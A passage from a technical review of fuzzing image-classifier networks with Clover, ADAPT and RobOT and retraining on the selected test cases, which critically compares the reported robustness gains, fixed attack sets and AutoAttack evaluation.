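|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, 30 minutes | 20.09 | 22.78 | 25.25 | 26.63 |
| ADAPT, 1 hour | 22.00 | 25.16 | 28.96 | 31.23 |
| ADAPT, 2 hours | 22.87 | 27.57 | 33.06 | 35.32 |
| ADAPT, 5 hours | 23.30 | 29.83 | 37.57 | 41.76 |
| RobOT, 30 minutes | 21.64 | 25.73 | 30.76 | 33.92 |
| RobOT, 1 hour | 23.19 | 28.08 | 34.95 | 38.86 |
| RobOT, 2 hours | 23.34 | 29.57 | 38.19 | 43.21 |
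| RobOT, 5 hours | 24.69 | 31.41 | 40.06 | 46.90 |
| Clover, 30 minutes | 42.19 | 51.36 | 57.77 | 60.80 |
| Clover, 1 hour | 41.97 | 52.26 | 61.46 | 66.47 |
| Clover, 2 hours | 41.52 | 51.73 | 61.41 | 67.73 |
| Clover, 5 hours | 40.32 | 50.26 | 63.33 | 69.53 |

Increasing the fuzzing time from half an hour to five hours did not help Clover with a suite of 1,000, where its mean gain fell from 42.19 to 40.32 points, but it raised the gain from 60.80 to 69.53 with a suite of 6,000, the largest size. With half an hour of fuzzing, doubling the suite from 1,000 to 2,000 added 9.17 points, slightly more than the 8.73 points that the extra four and a half hours added for the largest suite.

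This makes sense because Clover fills a suite of 1,000 from only the 1,000 seeds whose best test cases have the highest CC. Half an hour is probably enough to find that many with a CC close to 1. Since CC can't go above 1, further fuzzing mostly changes the order of test cases that already have nearly the same score. A suite of 6,000 also includes test cases lower in the ranking, where CC still has room to rise.

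The slight fall comes mainly from Fashion-MNIST. As fuzzing time increased, the gain on that network dropped from 61.12 to 55.76 points with a suite of 1,000, and from 70.86 to 63.03 with a suite of 2,000. The gains on the other three networks rose a little over the same increase in time with suites of 2,000. Wang and colleagues found that individual runs stayed within 1% of the reported results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the top of the CC ranking gradually fills with one kind of garment that the network confuses in the same way. The paper's measures of variety wouldn't reveal this, because they count only seeds and the wrong labels found for each seed.

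ADAPT and RobOT benefited more than Clover from extra fuzzing time. With suites of 6,000 test cases, extending fuzzing from half an hour to five hours added 15.13 points for ADAPT and 12.98 for RobOT, but with suites of 1,000 it added only about 3 points for either. These fuzzers were still reaching new seeds throughout the run, whereas Clover takes a first gradient step on every seed at the start. After half an hour, ADAPT could have visited at most 180 seeds, so a suite of 6,000 would have needed an average of at least 33 test cases per seed.

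Some of the short runs may not have produced enough test cases to fill the larger suites. At their average rates, in half an hour ADAPT would have made about 2,100 test cases for Fashion-MNIST and 2,400 for CIFAR-100, and RobOT about 1,900 for CIFAR-100. If the suites labelled 4,000 and 6,000 were smaller than their labels, part of the apparent benefit of longer runs comes from having more test cases.

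Changing the fuzzer made a larger difference than changing the fuzzing time or the suite size. Half an hour of Clover with a suite of 1,000 test cases gave a slightly higher mean gain than five hours of ADAPT with a suite of 6,000. With 2,000 test cases, half an hour of Clover also beat RobOT's best mean gain by 4.46 points. Neither result holds on SVHN, where Clover gained 23.29 points from 1,000 test cases after half an hour and ADAPT gained 31.34 from its largest suite after five hours.

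Clover's lead comes partly from how it makes test cases and partly from its better selection rule. Wang and colleagues give a rough way to separate the two. On pools of test cases made by other methods, random selection gave a mean gain of 34.88 points and Clover's rule gave 41.09. The complete Clover method, which makes its own pool, averaged 55.01. By these figures, the test cases account for about 14 points and the rule for about 6, although the pools also differed in size and in the number of seeds they covered.

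An engineer using a fuzzer like Clover would therefore do better to stop after about an hour and put the remaining effort into a larger suite. For the largest suite, the second half hour added 5.67 points, while the next four hours added 3.06. But 6,000 test cases already equal 13% of the number of original training images for the CIFAR-10 network (45,000), above the customary 10%.

### How Clover divides its attempts

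Clover gives productive seeds more attempts, using a formula that Wang and colleagues call the seed's energy:

energy(x) = ⌈ m · I(x) / Ī ⌉

Here m is the average number of attempts per seed the engineer asks for, I(x) is the seed's success count, and Ī is the mean count over all seeds. The brackets mean rounding up. Every count starts at 1 and rises by 1 if the first gradient step produces a failure. It also rises by 1 each time an attempt beats the seed's highest CC so far, but other failures don't raise it.

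Suppose m is 5 and three seeds have counts of 1, 2 and 6, so the mean count is 3. The first seed's energy is 5 × 1/3 = 1.67, which rounds up to 2. The second gets 3.33, which rounds up to 4, and the third gets 10. Rounding up raises the total from 15 attempts to 16 and ensures that every seed gets at least one.

The size of the seed's group also limits the number of attempts, because each attempt borrows a change from a different member. A seed with an energy of 10 in a group of four gets only three attempts, and a seed on its own gets one. On CIFAR-100, where the average group is very small, this cap probably overrides the formula for many seeds.

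Clover recalculates the energies only after each full pass through the seed list. With 18,000 seeds and an m of 5, one pass takes about 90,000 attempts. The five-hour run on CIFAR-10 saved 144,247 test cases, so it made only about two passes unless a large share of the attempts failed. During the first pass every count is 1 or 2, so the formula gives all seeds nearly the same energy.

This may help explain why m had little effect. When Wang and colleagues set it to 3, 7 or 9, the robustness gain changed by at most 4% of its original value. The total time stayed at five hours, so a larger m meant longer visits to each seed and fewer passes over the list. The experiment therefore compared ways of dividing the same fuzzing time, and it doesn't show that the total time spent on each seed is unimportant. ADAPT's 10 seconds per seed is a more serious problem, because at that pace the fuzzer never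 reaches most seeds.

### The perturbation limit

Unlike the other three, the perturbation limit, ε, changes which images count as test cases. Reducing ε from Clover's normal 0.05 to 0.01 cut the robustness gain by 46% to 51%. At 0.03, the gain ranged from 14% lower to 6% higher than at 0.05, depending on the network and suite size. At 0.07, it was 0% to 12% higher than at 0.05. Most of the benefit was therefore already present at 0.03.

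Clover's normal limit of 0.05 is about 13 on a scale from 0 to 255, and 0.07 is about 18. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 on that scale, or about 0.031.

Wang and colleagues expected a larger limit to help but leave the reasons to future work. A mismatch with the images used for scoring could be one reason, but it doesn't easily explain why the gain fell by about half on all four networks. A network retrained on images altered by at most 0.01 may do badly on images altered by 0.03, because its retraining included no changes that large. But the FGSM images moved each pixel by 0.03 for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN and by only 0.01 for the two CIFAR networks, so a mismatch should have hurt the first two networks much more.

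A weaker search doesn't seem to be the cause either. Clover takes ε/δ small gradient steps on each attempt, where δ is the size of the random shifts used to compute CC. With δ at 0.01, lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the number of steps from five to one. But raising δ to 0.05 while keeping ε at 0.05 also cuts the steps to one, and that lowered the gain by no more than 2%.

A tighter limit on the size of the alterations probably leaves the fuzzer with fewer failures that the network makes confidently, which are the ones Clover looks for. The results were practically unchanged when Wang and colleagues switched the distance measure from L-infinity to L2 and adjusted the limits to keep the test cases about as far from their seeds as before.

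The engineer should set ε according to the kind of change the network will have to withstand, and can then adjust the time and the suite size. A larger gain alone does not justify raising ε, because larger alterations make the seed's label less reliable and may do more harm to clean accuracy.

### When more time doesn't help

On networks that have already had adversarial training, extra fuzzing time can produce more test cases but little more variety. In two hours, RobOT found only 2,977 and 2,772 test cases for the two adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks, too few for a suite of 4,000. In five hours it found 7,075 for the more heavily trained network, but these came from only 134 seeds. A suite of 1,000 already included test cases from 125 of those seeds, so a larger suite would mostly have added variants of the same images.

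In one case, RobOT and ADAPT found no failures in a CIFAR-10 network in 24 hours, which left nothing to select from. Clover found more than 5,000 in the same network in five hours. The network was ready-made and had about 7.7 million weights. Its developers had used an automated search to find a good design and adversarial training on attacked images only.

The network does have failures. Its reported accuracy is 82.88% on clean images and 50.60% under PGD. If both figures refer to the whole test set, PGD turns about 32 in every 100 images from correct to incorrect, and the network gets about 17 others wrong without any attack.

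The PGD figure doesn't prove that the two fuzzers missed failures within their own limits, because Wang and colleagues quote it without its perturbation limit, and PGD may have been free to make larger changes. Clover's 5,000 test cases are better evidence, since the same team ran all three fuzzers on the same network. But Clover limits the largest change to any pixel, while the other two limit the L2 distance, so the limits may not have been equivalent.

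Still, lack of time is an unlikely explanation. At 10 seconds per seed, ADAPT could try 8,640 of the 10,000 test images in 24 hours. Judging by PGD's success rate, about 2,800 of those would have been vulnerable to an attack of that strength. A fuzzer that fails on thousands of vulnerable images needs a different search method rather than more time. RobOT stops after three attempts on an image, and ADAPT alters images to activate neurons, whether or not this brings them closer to being misclassified.

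A mismatch in how the tools prepared images for this network could also explain the total of zero. Exactly zero is surprising because ADAPT found 68,530 test cases on another CIFAR-10 network, which had been trained only on attacked images. Wang and colleagues checked the runs and saw both tools altering images and testing the labels as usual, but they say they can't tell whether the time, the algorithms or some unknown factor caused the result. They left the network out of their analysis.

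### Batch fuzzing

How much fuzzing fits into an hour depends on the software as well as the method. A graphics processor can run a network on a hundred images in little more time than on one, but most fuzzers use a loop from ordinary software testing that handles one input at a time. TensorFuzz ran the network on batches, but it altered the images and updated the coverage outside the batched step. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, rebuilt the whole loop so that every step works on a batch.

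Their fuzzer stores the permitted range of every pixel in an extra layer in front of the network and checks the labels in another layer behind it. Each round then works as follows:

1. It draws a batch of images from the queue, favouring those with high energy.
2. It alters the whole batch in one of three ways: with gradient steps like those of PGD (half of the time), with random noise, or by pushing pixels toward the edges of their ranges.
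3. It moves any pixel that has left its range back to the edge.
4. It runs the network once on the whole batch.
5. It returns an altered image to the queue if the image activates a new neuron or changes the network's label. New coverage earns an energy of 10 and a failure earns 100.

The step size is a fraction of each pixel's permitted range. If a pixel may vary by 0.06 in total and the fraction is 0.1, the step is 0.006. One version of the fuzzer computes the step separately for each pixel, and a simpler version uses the average range for all pixels.

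Zhang and Sui compared both versions with a DeepHunter-style one-at-a-time fuzzer that they wrote in the same framework. The table shows results for the version with separate step sizes.

| Data set | Images per batch | Attempts per second, one at a time | Attempts per second, batch | Failures, one at a time | Failures, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 14–15 | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
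| CIFAR-100 | 99–100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 199 | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

With batches, the fuzzer ran 5 times faster on the small traffic-sign networks and 34 to 40 times faster on the larger ones. Batching accounts for nearly all of this speedup, since the simpler version was almost as fast.

The batch fuzzer also had much less time. It ran for 60 seconds on each network, while the one-at-a-time fuzzer had 60 seconds for each image, or more than three hours for the 199 CIFAR-100 images. After one hour, the one-at-a-time fuzzer was about 50,000 failures behind on CIFAR-100 and about 15,000 behind on TinyImageNet. The traffic-sign results are less clear, because the one-hour figures imply that the one-at-a-time fuzzer had already found about 40,000 failures, twice the total in the table.

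The batch fuzzer seems to find more failures because a larger share of its attempts succeed, although Zhang and Sui attribute the difference to speed. On CIFAR-100, the one-at-a-time fuzzer made about 181,000 attempts, and roughly one in twelve produced a failure. The batch fuzzer made only about 63,000, but almost all of them produced one. It draws from one queue for all the images and gives a failure ten times the energy of an image that only adds coverage. It can therefore keep altering images that the network already gets wrong, while the other fuzzer has to spend a full minute on each image, however rarely that image produces a failure.

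The times to the first failure are also doubtful. They range from 0.06 to 1.2 seconds for the batch fuzzer, but are just over 60 seconds on all three data sets for the one-at-a-time fuzzer. At 79.6 attempts per second, that fuzzer would have made almost 4,800 unsuccessful attempts on the traffic signs, where the batch fuzzer succeeded almost at once. More likely, the one-at-a-time fuzzer recorded its failures only when its minute on each image was over.

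Zhang and Sui didn't retrain any networks, and these pools would make poor training data. The 61,527 CIFAR-100 failures come from at most 199 photographs, an average of more than 300 versions of each. The speed would be more useful for fuzzing more seeds. At 524 attempts per second, a fuzzer could make five attempts on each of 18,000 seeds in about three minutes, compared with more than an hour and a half at 15.2 per second. Both rates come from a recent processor with 96 gigabytes of memory, eight times as much as the machine in the Clover experiments had.

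Larger batches leave less time for each image. When Zhang and Sui varied the batch size within a fixed 60 seconds, every batch size beat fuzzing one image at a time, but the number of failures per image fell as batches grew from 10 to 50 to about 100. This may be a good trade-off for retraining, because Clover's suites used only one test case from each seed.

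## Retraining on the chosen cases and checking the gain

Once the engineer has a suite, they give each test case its seed's label, mix the suite with the original training data and train the existing network a little longer. These steps are mostly routine, but measuring the gain is harder, and the usual method probably overstates it.

### The retraining step

RobOT's networks trained for 10 extra epochs, or 40 on CIFAR-10. In the Clover experiments, Wang and colleagues retrained every network for up to 40 epochs, stopping early if it was no longer improving and restoring its best weights. They kept the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, at the value it had reached by the end of the original training. For three of the four networks this was 0.0001, a tenth of the starting rate. A low rate lets the network adjust to the new images without losing much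 of what it has learned. The SVHN network had finished its original training before the rate was first reduced, so its retraining used the starting rate of 0.001.

When a suite of 1,000 test cases is added to 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, it makes up only one in 46 of the training images, so a batch of 128 would contain about three test cases. But the network trains on each test case up to 40 times, and this was enough to raise its accuracy on attacked images by 54.45 points.

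### When the inherited label is wrong

A test case's inherited label can be wrong if the alteration changes or hides the content. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, and thick fog can make a speed limit sign of 30 indistinguishable from one of 80. The driving scenes that DeepXplore turned completely white are an extreme case.

Pixel limits can also be too loose. Two images with different labels can share an altered version once ε reaches half the L-infinity distance between them. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey square is within 0.5 of every image, so at that limit it counts as an altered version of every digit. In the RobOT experiments by Wang and colleagues, the PGD attack on MNIST took ten steps of 0.05, which could move a pixel by 0.5 unless the code set a tighter limit. PGD is unlikely to produce a plain grey square, but a limit of 0.5 allows some images that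 have no correct label.

A seed may also have had the wrong label from the start. Suppose someone labelled a photograph of a dog as a cat. If the network classifies it as a dog, the fuzzer counts this as a failure, and retraining then trains the network to label the dog as a cat. Clover's selection rule could select more of these cases, because it favours failures in which the network is confident of the label counted as wrong.

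The Clover networks misclassified 7.84% of their CIFAR-10 training images and 27.22% of their CIFAR-100 training images before any attack. If the 18,000 seeds for each dataset were a random sample, about 1,400 CIFAR-10 seeds and 4,900 CIFAR-100 seeds were already misclassified. Most of these were probably the network's mistakes, but any mislabelled seeds are likely to be among them. An engineer could check their labels by hand before fuzzing, starting with the seeds on which the network is most confident.

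Clover can also use seeds without labels by taking the network's own prediction as the correct label. The CIFAR-100 network classifies only 61.49% of test images correctly, so about 39 in 100 seeds taken from new photographs would get a wrong label. Such labels may be acceptable for finding where the network's predictions are unstable, but they are a poor basis for retraining.

### Starting afresh or from the old weights

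Most studies continue from the network's existing weights. Durán and Felderer (2022), in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*, compared this with two alternatives. They used one network for German traffic signs and another for Intel's photographs of natural scenes, which fall into six classes. They made FGSM versions of some training images, 5,000 for the signs and 3,000 for the scenes, and retrained in three ways:

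- from scratch, on the original and altered images together
- from the old weights, on the same mixture
- from the old weights, on the altered images alone

For each way, they ranked the available images by one of two surprise scores (LSA and DSA), by neuron coverage or at random. They then retrained on the top-ranked images 20 times, using a different number of images each time and always starting from the same point. The table gives the best of the 20 accuracies, in percent. The scoring set contained every test image and an FGSM version of each. The original networks scored 58.9% on the signs and 47.7% on the scenes.

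| Data set and method | LSA | DSA | Neuron coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, from scratch | 96.7 | 96.5 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Signs, old weights | 95.0 | 95.3 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| Signs, old weights, altered images only | 89.0 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| Scenes, from scratch | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| Scenes, old weights | 66.9 | 69.5 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| Scenes, old weights, altered images only | 62.6 | 64.8 | 60.5 | 63.0 |

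Retraining from scratch gave the highest accuracy under every ranking, on average 2.4 points more than continuing from the old weights on the signs and 2.9 more on the scenes. Durán and Felderer still recommend continuing from the old weights and ranking by DSA, because this needed fewer images. That combination reached its best accuracy with 14,400 of the 36,366 images on the signs and 11,900 of the 14,224 on the scenes.

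Retraining on altered images alone worked well when the number of images was very limited. With 5,000 images from the mixed set of signs, the network reached 86.0% accuracy with either surprise score and 82.0% with random choice, compared with 89.0% to 89.8% for altered images alone. A random 5,000 from the mixed set would include only about 690 altered images. Ranking by neuron coverage lowered accuracy to 40.0%, from the original network's 58.9%.

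The evidence for differences between rankings is weaker than the evidence for differences between starting points. Surprise scores had the best result in five of the six rows, but never beat random choice by more than 1.8 points, and chance could account for much of that margin. On the signs, when retraining started from the old weights, neuron coverage and random choice both did best with all 36,366 images. They had therefore selected the same data, yet their results differed by 0.9 points. Taking the best of 20 results on the scoring set also favours whichever ranking has the luckiest run.

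The time needed depends on the ranking metric. For the signs, computing LSA took a minute and a half, DSA took 25 minutes, and neuron coverage took more than three hours.

The scores combine ordinary and attacked images, so they don't show how much accuracy the networks lost on ordinary images. A score of 89% could mean 98% on ordinary images and 80% on attacked ones, or the reverse. This matters most for the networks retrained only on altered images, since retraining without the originals could more easily reduce their accuracy on ordinary images.

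### One round or several

When RobOT's loop repeats, the earlier test cases stay in the training data. This should help keep old failures from returning, but the training set grows with each round. With 5,000 new test cases per round, a training set of 50,000 would reach 75,000 after five rounds. At 40 epochs per round, the network would also have trained for 200 extra epochs.

Compared with adversarial training, the loop looks for failures only occasionally, so it can afford a slower, more varied search.

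The published experiments provide little evidence about how many rounds of retraining are worthwhile. RobOT and Clover were both tested after a single retraining, and the 20 results for each ranking in the study by Durán and Felderer came from separate retrainings rather than successive rounds. The closest evidence is Sensei's lead of 10 to 27 points over a single retraining, but Sensei also trained for far more epochs. A useful experiment would compare one round using 5,000 test cases with five rounds using 1,000 each, keeping the number of epochs and total fuzzing time the same.

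### The cost in clean accuracy

Retraining lowered the clean accuracy of RobOT's networks only slightly, except on SVHN, where it fell by 1.71 points. The losses in the Clover experiments were also small. The table gives clean accuracy in percent before retraining and mean clean accuracy after retraining on each fuzzer's suites.

| Network and data set | Before | ADAPT | RobOT | Clover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
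| VGG-16, Fashion-MNIST | 93.77 | 93.56 | 93.59 | 93.60 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 88.98 | 89.40 | 89.24 | 89.53 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 88.45 | 87.53 | 87.77 | 87.56 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 61.49 | 60.57 | 60.51 | 60.59 |

Mean clean accuracy never fell by as much as one point. The largest suites may have lowered it more, but the published figures combine all suite sizes. Clean accuracy rose on SVHN with every fuzzer, perhaps because that network hadn't finished learning and benefited from 40 more epochs at the full learning rate. Retraining it for the same 40 epochs on only the original images would have shown how much of the rise came from the extra training.

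Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy more than retraining with Clover did on the same networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 4.19 points with half of each batch attacked and by 6.87 with all of it attacked, compared with 0.89 for Clover. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding drops were 2.29, 4.75 and 0.90 points. On SVHN, adversarial training with fully attacked batches lowered accuracy by more than 70%, and Wang and colleagues left that network out.

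Retraining with Clover's largest suite raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on attacked images by 81.22 points and lowered its clean accuracy by less than a point. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost about eight points of clean accuracy and was still much less accurate under attack, but the two networks were tested very differently.

### How a network can pass a fixed attack set

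To score Clover, Wang and colleagues made 20,000 FGSM and PGD images for each network, using test images and the original network's gradients, and tested the network on the same images before and after retraining. Durán and Felderer did the same with only FGSM. None of these images were used in retraining, so the network couldn't have memorised them. But the attacks targeted the original network's weaknesses, and the retrained network may have different ones.

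A classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can show the problem. The seed is at (0, 0), its correct label is "cat", and each input may change by up to 1. The old network outputs "dog" whenever x₁ is greater than 0.5. Its gradient points along x₁, so FGSM moves the seed to (1, 0) and succeeds. That point goes into the fixed attack set.

Suppose retraining shifts the boundary so that the network labels an input "dog" only when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1.5. It then labels (1, 0) correctly, but the new gradient points along both inputs. A new FGSM attack therefore moves the seed to (1, 1), which the network labels "dog" because the sum is 2.

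| Point | Old network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the seed | cat | cat |
| (1, 0), from the attack on the old network | dog | cat |
| (1, 1), from a fresh attack | dog | dog |

Robust accuracy for this seed rises from 0 to 100% on the fixed set but stays at 0 under a fresh attack. Retraining did reduce the share of permitted points that the network gets wrong, from 25% to about 3%, but an attacker needs only one such point and can find it directly by following the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs instead of two, so weaknesses can remain in many more directions.

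A fixed set of adversarial examples is still useful for testing the new network. Such examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for, so passing the set is evidence that the new network resists an attacker who has only the old one. This might matter to a company that keeps its new network secret. Passing is much weaker evidence that the new network resists someone who can attack it directly.

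### Which procedure RobOT follows

The RobOT paper describes two ways to measure robustness. It formally defines robustness as a network's accuracy on adversarial examples made by attacking that same network. The retraining loop applies this definition to the current network in every round, so each round needs fresh attacks. In the experiments, though, Wang and colleagues describe combining 10,000 FGSM and 10,000 PGD images into one validation set "for each dataset" and measuring every network's accuracy on it.

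Wang and colleagues' instructions for their RobOT code list one program that generates adversarial inputs both for selecting test cases and for evaluating robustness. This is consistent with a scoring set made in advance, but the program could also have been run again for each retrained network. The Clover experiments, which reused RobOT's attack code and followed its method of building the scoring set, used a fixed set, so RobOT's published gains were most likely measured on a fixed set too.

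The choice between the fixed set and fresh attacks also affects when the loop stops. If the required robustness were 80%, the CIFAR-10 network would reach it on the fixed set after one round with Clover's largest suite. With fresh attacks, as the definition requires, the loop might need many more rounds.

In RobOT's experiments on first-order loss (FOL), Wang and colleagues ran new attacks on retrained networks but published only the FOL values of the resulting images, not the networks' accuracy on them.

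The retrained networks' lower FOL values could mean that the networks were robust or that the gradient had become too small to guide the attack. Training can flatten the loss around an image without removing nearby failures, which FGSM and PGD may then miss. Only a stronger attack, or one that doesn't use gradients, could distinguish between these explanations.

### More accurate on attacked images than on ordinary ones

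Clover's results on CIFAR-100 give a specific reason to doubt the fixed set. After five hours of fuzzing, retraining on 6,000 test cases produced a gain of 62.98 points. A gain can't be larger than the final accuracy, so the retrained network must have classified at least 62.98% of the attacked images correctly. That is higher than the clean accuracy of both the original network (61.49%) and the networks retrained with Clover (60.59% on average).

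So unless this network had unusually high clean accuracy, it classified attacked images more accurately than ordinary ones. This comparison assumes that the attack set contains two versions of each of the 10,000 test images, as its size suggests. Attacks are supposed to make images harder to classify, so these had evidently stopped working on the retrained network.

A likely explanation is what researchers call label leaking, in which the alterations reveal the correct label. FGSM and PGD use that label to calculate whether to brighten or darken each pixel, so the resulting pattern depends on it. Suppose that attacks on the old network tend to brighten the upper edge of pictures labelled "ship" and darken that of pictures labelled "truck". A network retrained on thousands of these images, with their correct labels, can learn that a brightened upper edge means "ship". It could then correctly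 label some altered pictures of ships that it would misclassify unaltered.

A fresh attack with many steps would make this shortcut much less useful. If brightening the edge helped the retrained network recognise a ship, it would lower the loss, so the attack would search for a different alteration.

No such reversal appears on the other data sets, but label leaking could have raised the scores there too. On CIFAR-10, the network retrained on Clover's largest suite classified at least 81.22% of attacked images correctly, not far below its accuracy of about 87.6% on clean images.

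### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Machine-learning researchers now usually test robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run against the network under evaluation. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. The third searches for the smallest alteration that changes the label. The fourth changes random square patches and uses no gradients, so a flat loss doesn't stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four attacks.

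RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests CIFAR-10 networks using AutoAttack with an ε of 8/255, or about 0.031. By 2024, its best entries classified more than 70% of the attacked images correctly. They used far larger networks than ResNet-20 and millions of generated training images.

Clover's scoring attacks on CIFAR-10 were much weaker. FGSM changed each pixel by 0.01, and PGD took ten steps of about 0.0017, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.017.

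| CIFAR-10 network | Attack | Largest change to a pixel | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 retrained with Clover | Fixed FGSM and PGD images | 0.010 and 0.017 | At least 81.2 |
| PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues | Fresh PGD, 20 steps | 0.031 | 45.8 |
| Best RobustBench entries by 2024 | AutoAttack | 0.031 | More than 70 |

The first row can't be compared with the others at the same ε, because the Clover paper gives no result for scoring images at 0.031. Even if it did, a result on a fixed set of images would not be comparable to one from AutoAttack. The table therefore doesn't show that a ResNet-20 with 273,066 weights is more robust than the best networks on RobustBench. The gains on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN can't be compared with RobustBench results either, because RobustBench doesn't rank networks for those data sets.

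No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested fuzzer-retrained networks with AutoAttack or a fresh attack of similar strength. TwinFuzz comes closer by using different types of attack for retraining and scoring in its tests of generalised robustness, but the attacks it uses, DeepFool, BIM and MIM, are weaker tests than AutoAttack.

### Can a fixed set still rank the methods?

Wang and colleagues reasonably defend their design on the grounds that every fuzzer and selection rule starts from the same network and goes through the same retraining and scoring, so they can compare the methods' relative gains "in a controlled manner". On this view, the fixed set might rank the methods correctly even if it exaggerates every gain.

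This works if the set exaggerates all the gains about equally, but it probably favours methods whose test cases resemble the scoring images. Clover follows the loss gradient, as FGSM and PGD do, while ADAPT does not. A network retrained on Clover's images therefore has more chance to learn the patterns that FGSM and PGD produce. The CIFAR-100 result suggests that this can raise the score considerably.

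A fresh attack could even reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose method A raises accuracy on the fixed set to 80% and method B raises it to 60%, but under a fresh attack A's network falls to 5% and B's to 15%. The FGSM-trained networks that failed against PGD show that accuracy can drop this sharply.

The defence is more convincing for selection rules than for complete fuzzers, because all the rules choose from the same pool. Clover's rule beat random choice even in ADAPT's pool, which contained no FGSM or PGD images. In the RobOT experiments, DeepGini did worse than both FOL rules on the coverage tools' test cases. These rankings don't depend entirely on similarity to FGSM and PGD, but they come from test cases made in advance, so a fresh attack could change them.

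Any conclusion about how Clover compares with adversarial training would be even less certain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared their retrained networks with networks trained adversarially from the start. They suggest building Clover into each epoch of adversarial training as one way to make the comparison.

A better check would need little new work, because Clover's code, data and model weights are public. Someone could run AutoAttack on the original CIFAR-10 network, the versions retrained with ADAPT, RobOT and Clover, and the two adversarially trained versions. They could first use an ε of 0.017 to match the published scores, then 0.031 to match RobustBench. It would also be useful to run Clover again on its own retrained network, since that is how the next round of the loop would begin.

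## A selected subset compared with using everything

"Everything" can mean three different procedures: retraining on the whole pool, attacking every training image once, or adversarial training, which generates new examples throughout the run. These require very different amounts of computation, so how much selection saves depends on which one an engineer would otherwise use.

### Three meanings of "everything"

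The size of a whole pool depends on how the engineer generates the test cases. FGSM and PGD together give at most two test cases per image, or 100,000 for 50,000 images. A fuzzer can produce many more. Clover saved 144,247 test cases from 18,000 CIFAR-10 seeds, about eight per seed. At that rate, 50,000 seeds would yield about 400,000.

Attacking every training image once gives at most 50,000 test cases. Adversarial training attacks every image again in each epoch, so a 200-epoch run produces 10 million altered images, though it can discard each one after use. The table shows the work for 50,000 images, assuming seven steps per PGD attack.

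| Procedure | Altered images | Gradient calculations to make them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool with one FGSM and one PGD version of each image | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| One PGD attack on each image | 50,000 | 350,000 |
| Adversarial training for 200 epochs | 10,000,000 | 70,000,000 |

Standard training needs one gradient calculation per image to update the weights. Adversarial training with seven attack steps needs eight, which is consistent with the estimate in *Less is More* (2023) that adversarial training takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as standard training.

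Selecting a suite from a finished pool reduces retraining time but not the time needed to generate the pool. Wang and colleagues took less than ten seconds to choose 6,000 test cases from Clover's largest pool, which held 471,795 and had taken five hours to generate. To reduce generation time as well, an engineer has to choose which images to attack before running the attacks, as several methods for speeding up adversarial training do.

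### Small suites with high CC

The best evidence that a smaller suite of test cases can improve robustness more than a larger one comes from the experiment in which Wang and colleagues divided the FGSM and PGD pool into five sections by contextual confidence (CC). They compared suites from the highest section with larger suites from the lowest: 1,000 test cases against 2,000, 2,000 against 4,000, and 4,000 against 6,000. The last column of the table gives the smaller suites' average lead. The other two columns give the robustness gains from suites of equal size, calculated from the differences that the paper lists in points and in percent.

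| Data set | Gain from 6,000 with lowest CC | Gain from 6,000 with highest CC | Mean lead of smaller high-CC suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.0 | 81.0 | 2.56 |
| SVHN | 27.8 | 49.2 | 8.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 18.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.4 | 31.2 | 6.02 |

The smaller suites did better on average on all four networks. The difference was smallest on Fashion-MNIST, where even the low-CC test cases gave a gain of 73 points, which left little room for improvement.

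So the quality of the test cases can outweigh their number. But the larger suites contained only the least useful part of the pool, which an engineer would have no reason to choose. The experiment doesn't show whether using the whole pool, which includes the high-CC test cases, would work better or worse than using the high-CC test cases alone.

A larger random suite is a fairer comparison, because it has about the same composition as the pool. In two of the Clover experiments on CIFAR-10, taken together, 6,000 high-CC test cases gave a gain of 56.4 points, while 10,000 random ones from the same pool gave 51.66. Selecting 10,000 test cases by CC gave 62.49, so a larger suite still helped when its test cases were well chosen.

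### The missing result for the whole pool

Wang and colleagues don't report results for retraining on an entire pool. Their appendices have a row for all the test cases each fuzzer generated, but it lists only the number of seeds, the number of distinct combinations of seed and wrong label, and the mean CC.

Clover's largest CIFAR-10 suite contained 6,000 of the 27,407 combinations in the pool, leaving out 78%. The pool's test cases were nearly as strong on average, with a mean CC of 0.98 compared with 0.99 for the suite. Robustness was also still improving at the largest suite size, and the last 2,000 test cases added an average of 6.20 points across the four networks. The whole pool would therefore probably score higher than any of the published suites, at least on the fixed attack set.

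Retraining on the whole pool could also do more damage to clean accuracy. Test cases make up 12% of the CIFAR-10 training images with a suite of 6,000, and would make up 76% with the whole pool. An experiment would also have to control the length of training, since 40 epochs on the larger set would update the weights 3.7 times as many times. Otherwise, a higher score for the whole pool might come from the extra updates.

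Similarly, the RobOT paper doesn't compare retraining on a subset with retraining on the whole of the same pool. Wang and colleagues retrained on 1% to 10% of some pools and on every test case from some short fuzzing runs.

Durán and Felderer's traffic-sign experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. When retraining started from the old weights, their best subset ranked by DSA beat the full set by about two points, though choosing the best of 20 results favours the subset. Only 5,000 of the 36,366 images in the full set were altered to make test cases, so at least 16,966 of the 21,966 images left out of the subset were ordinary photographs.

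### Better test cases or a better choice

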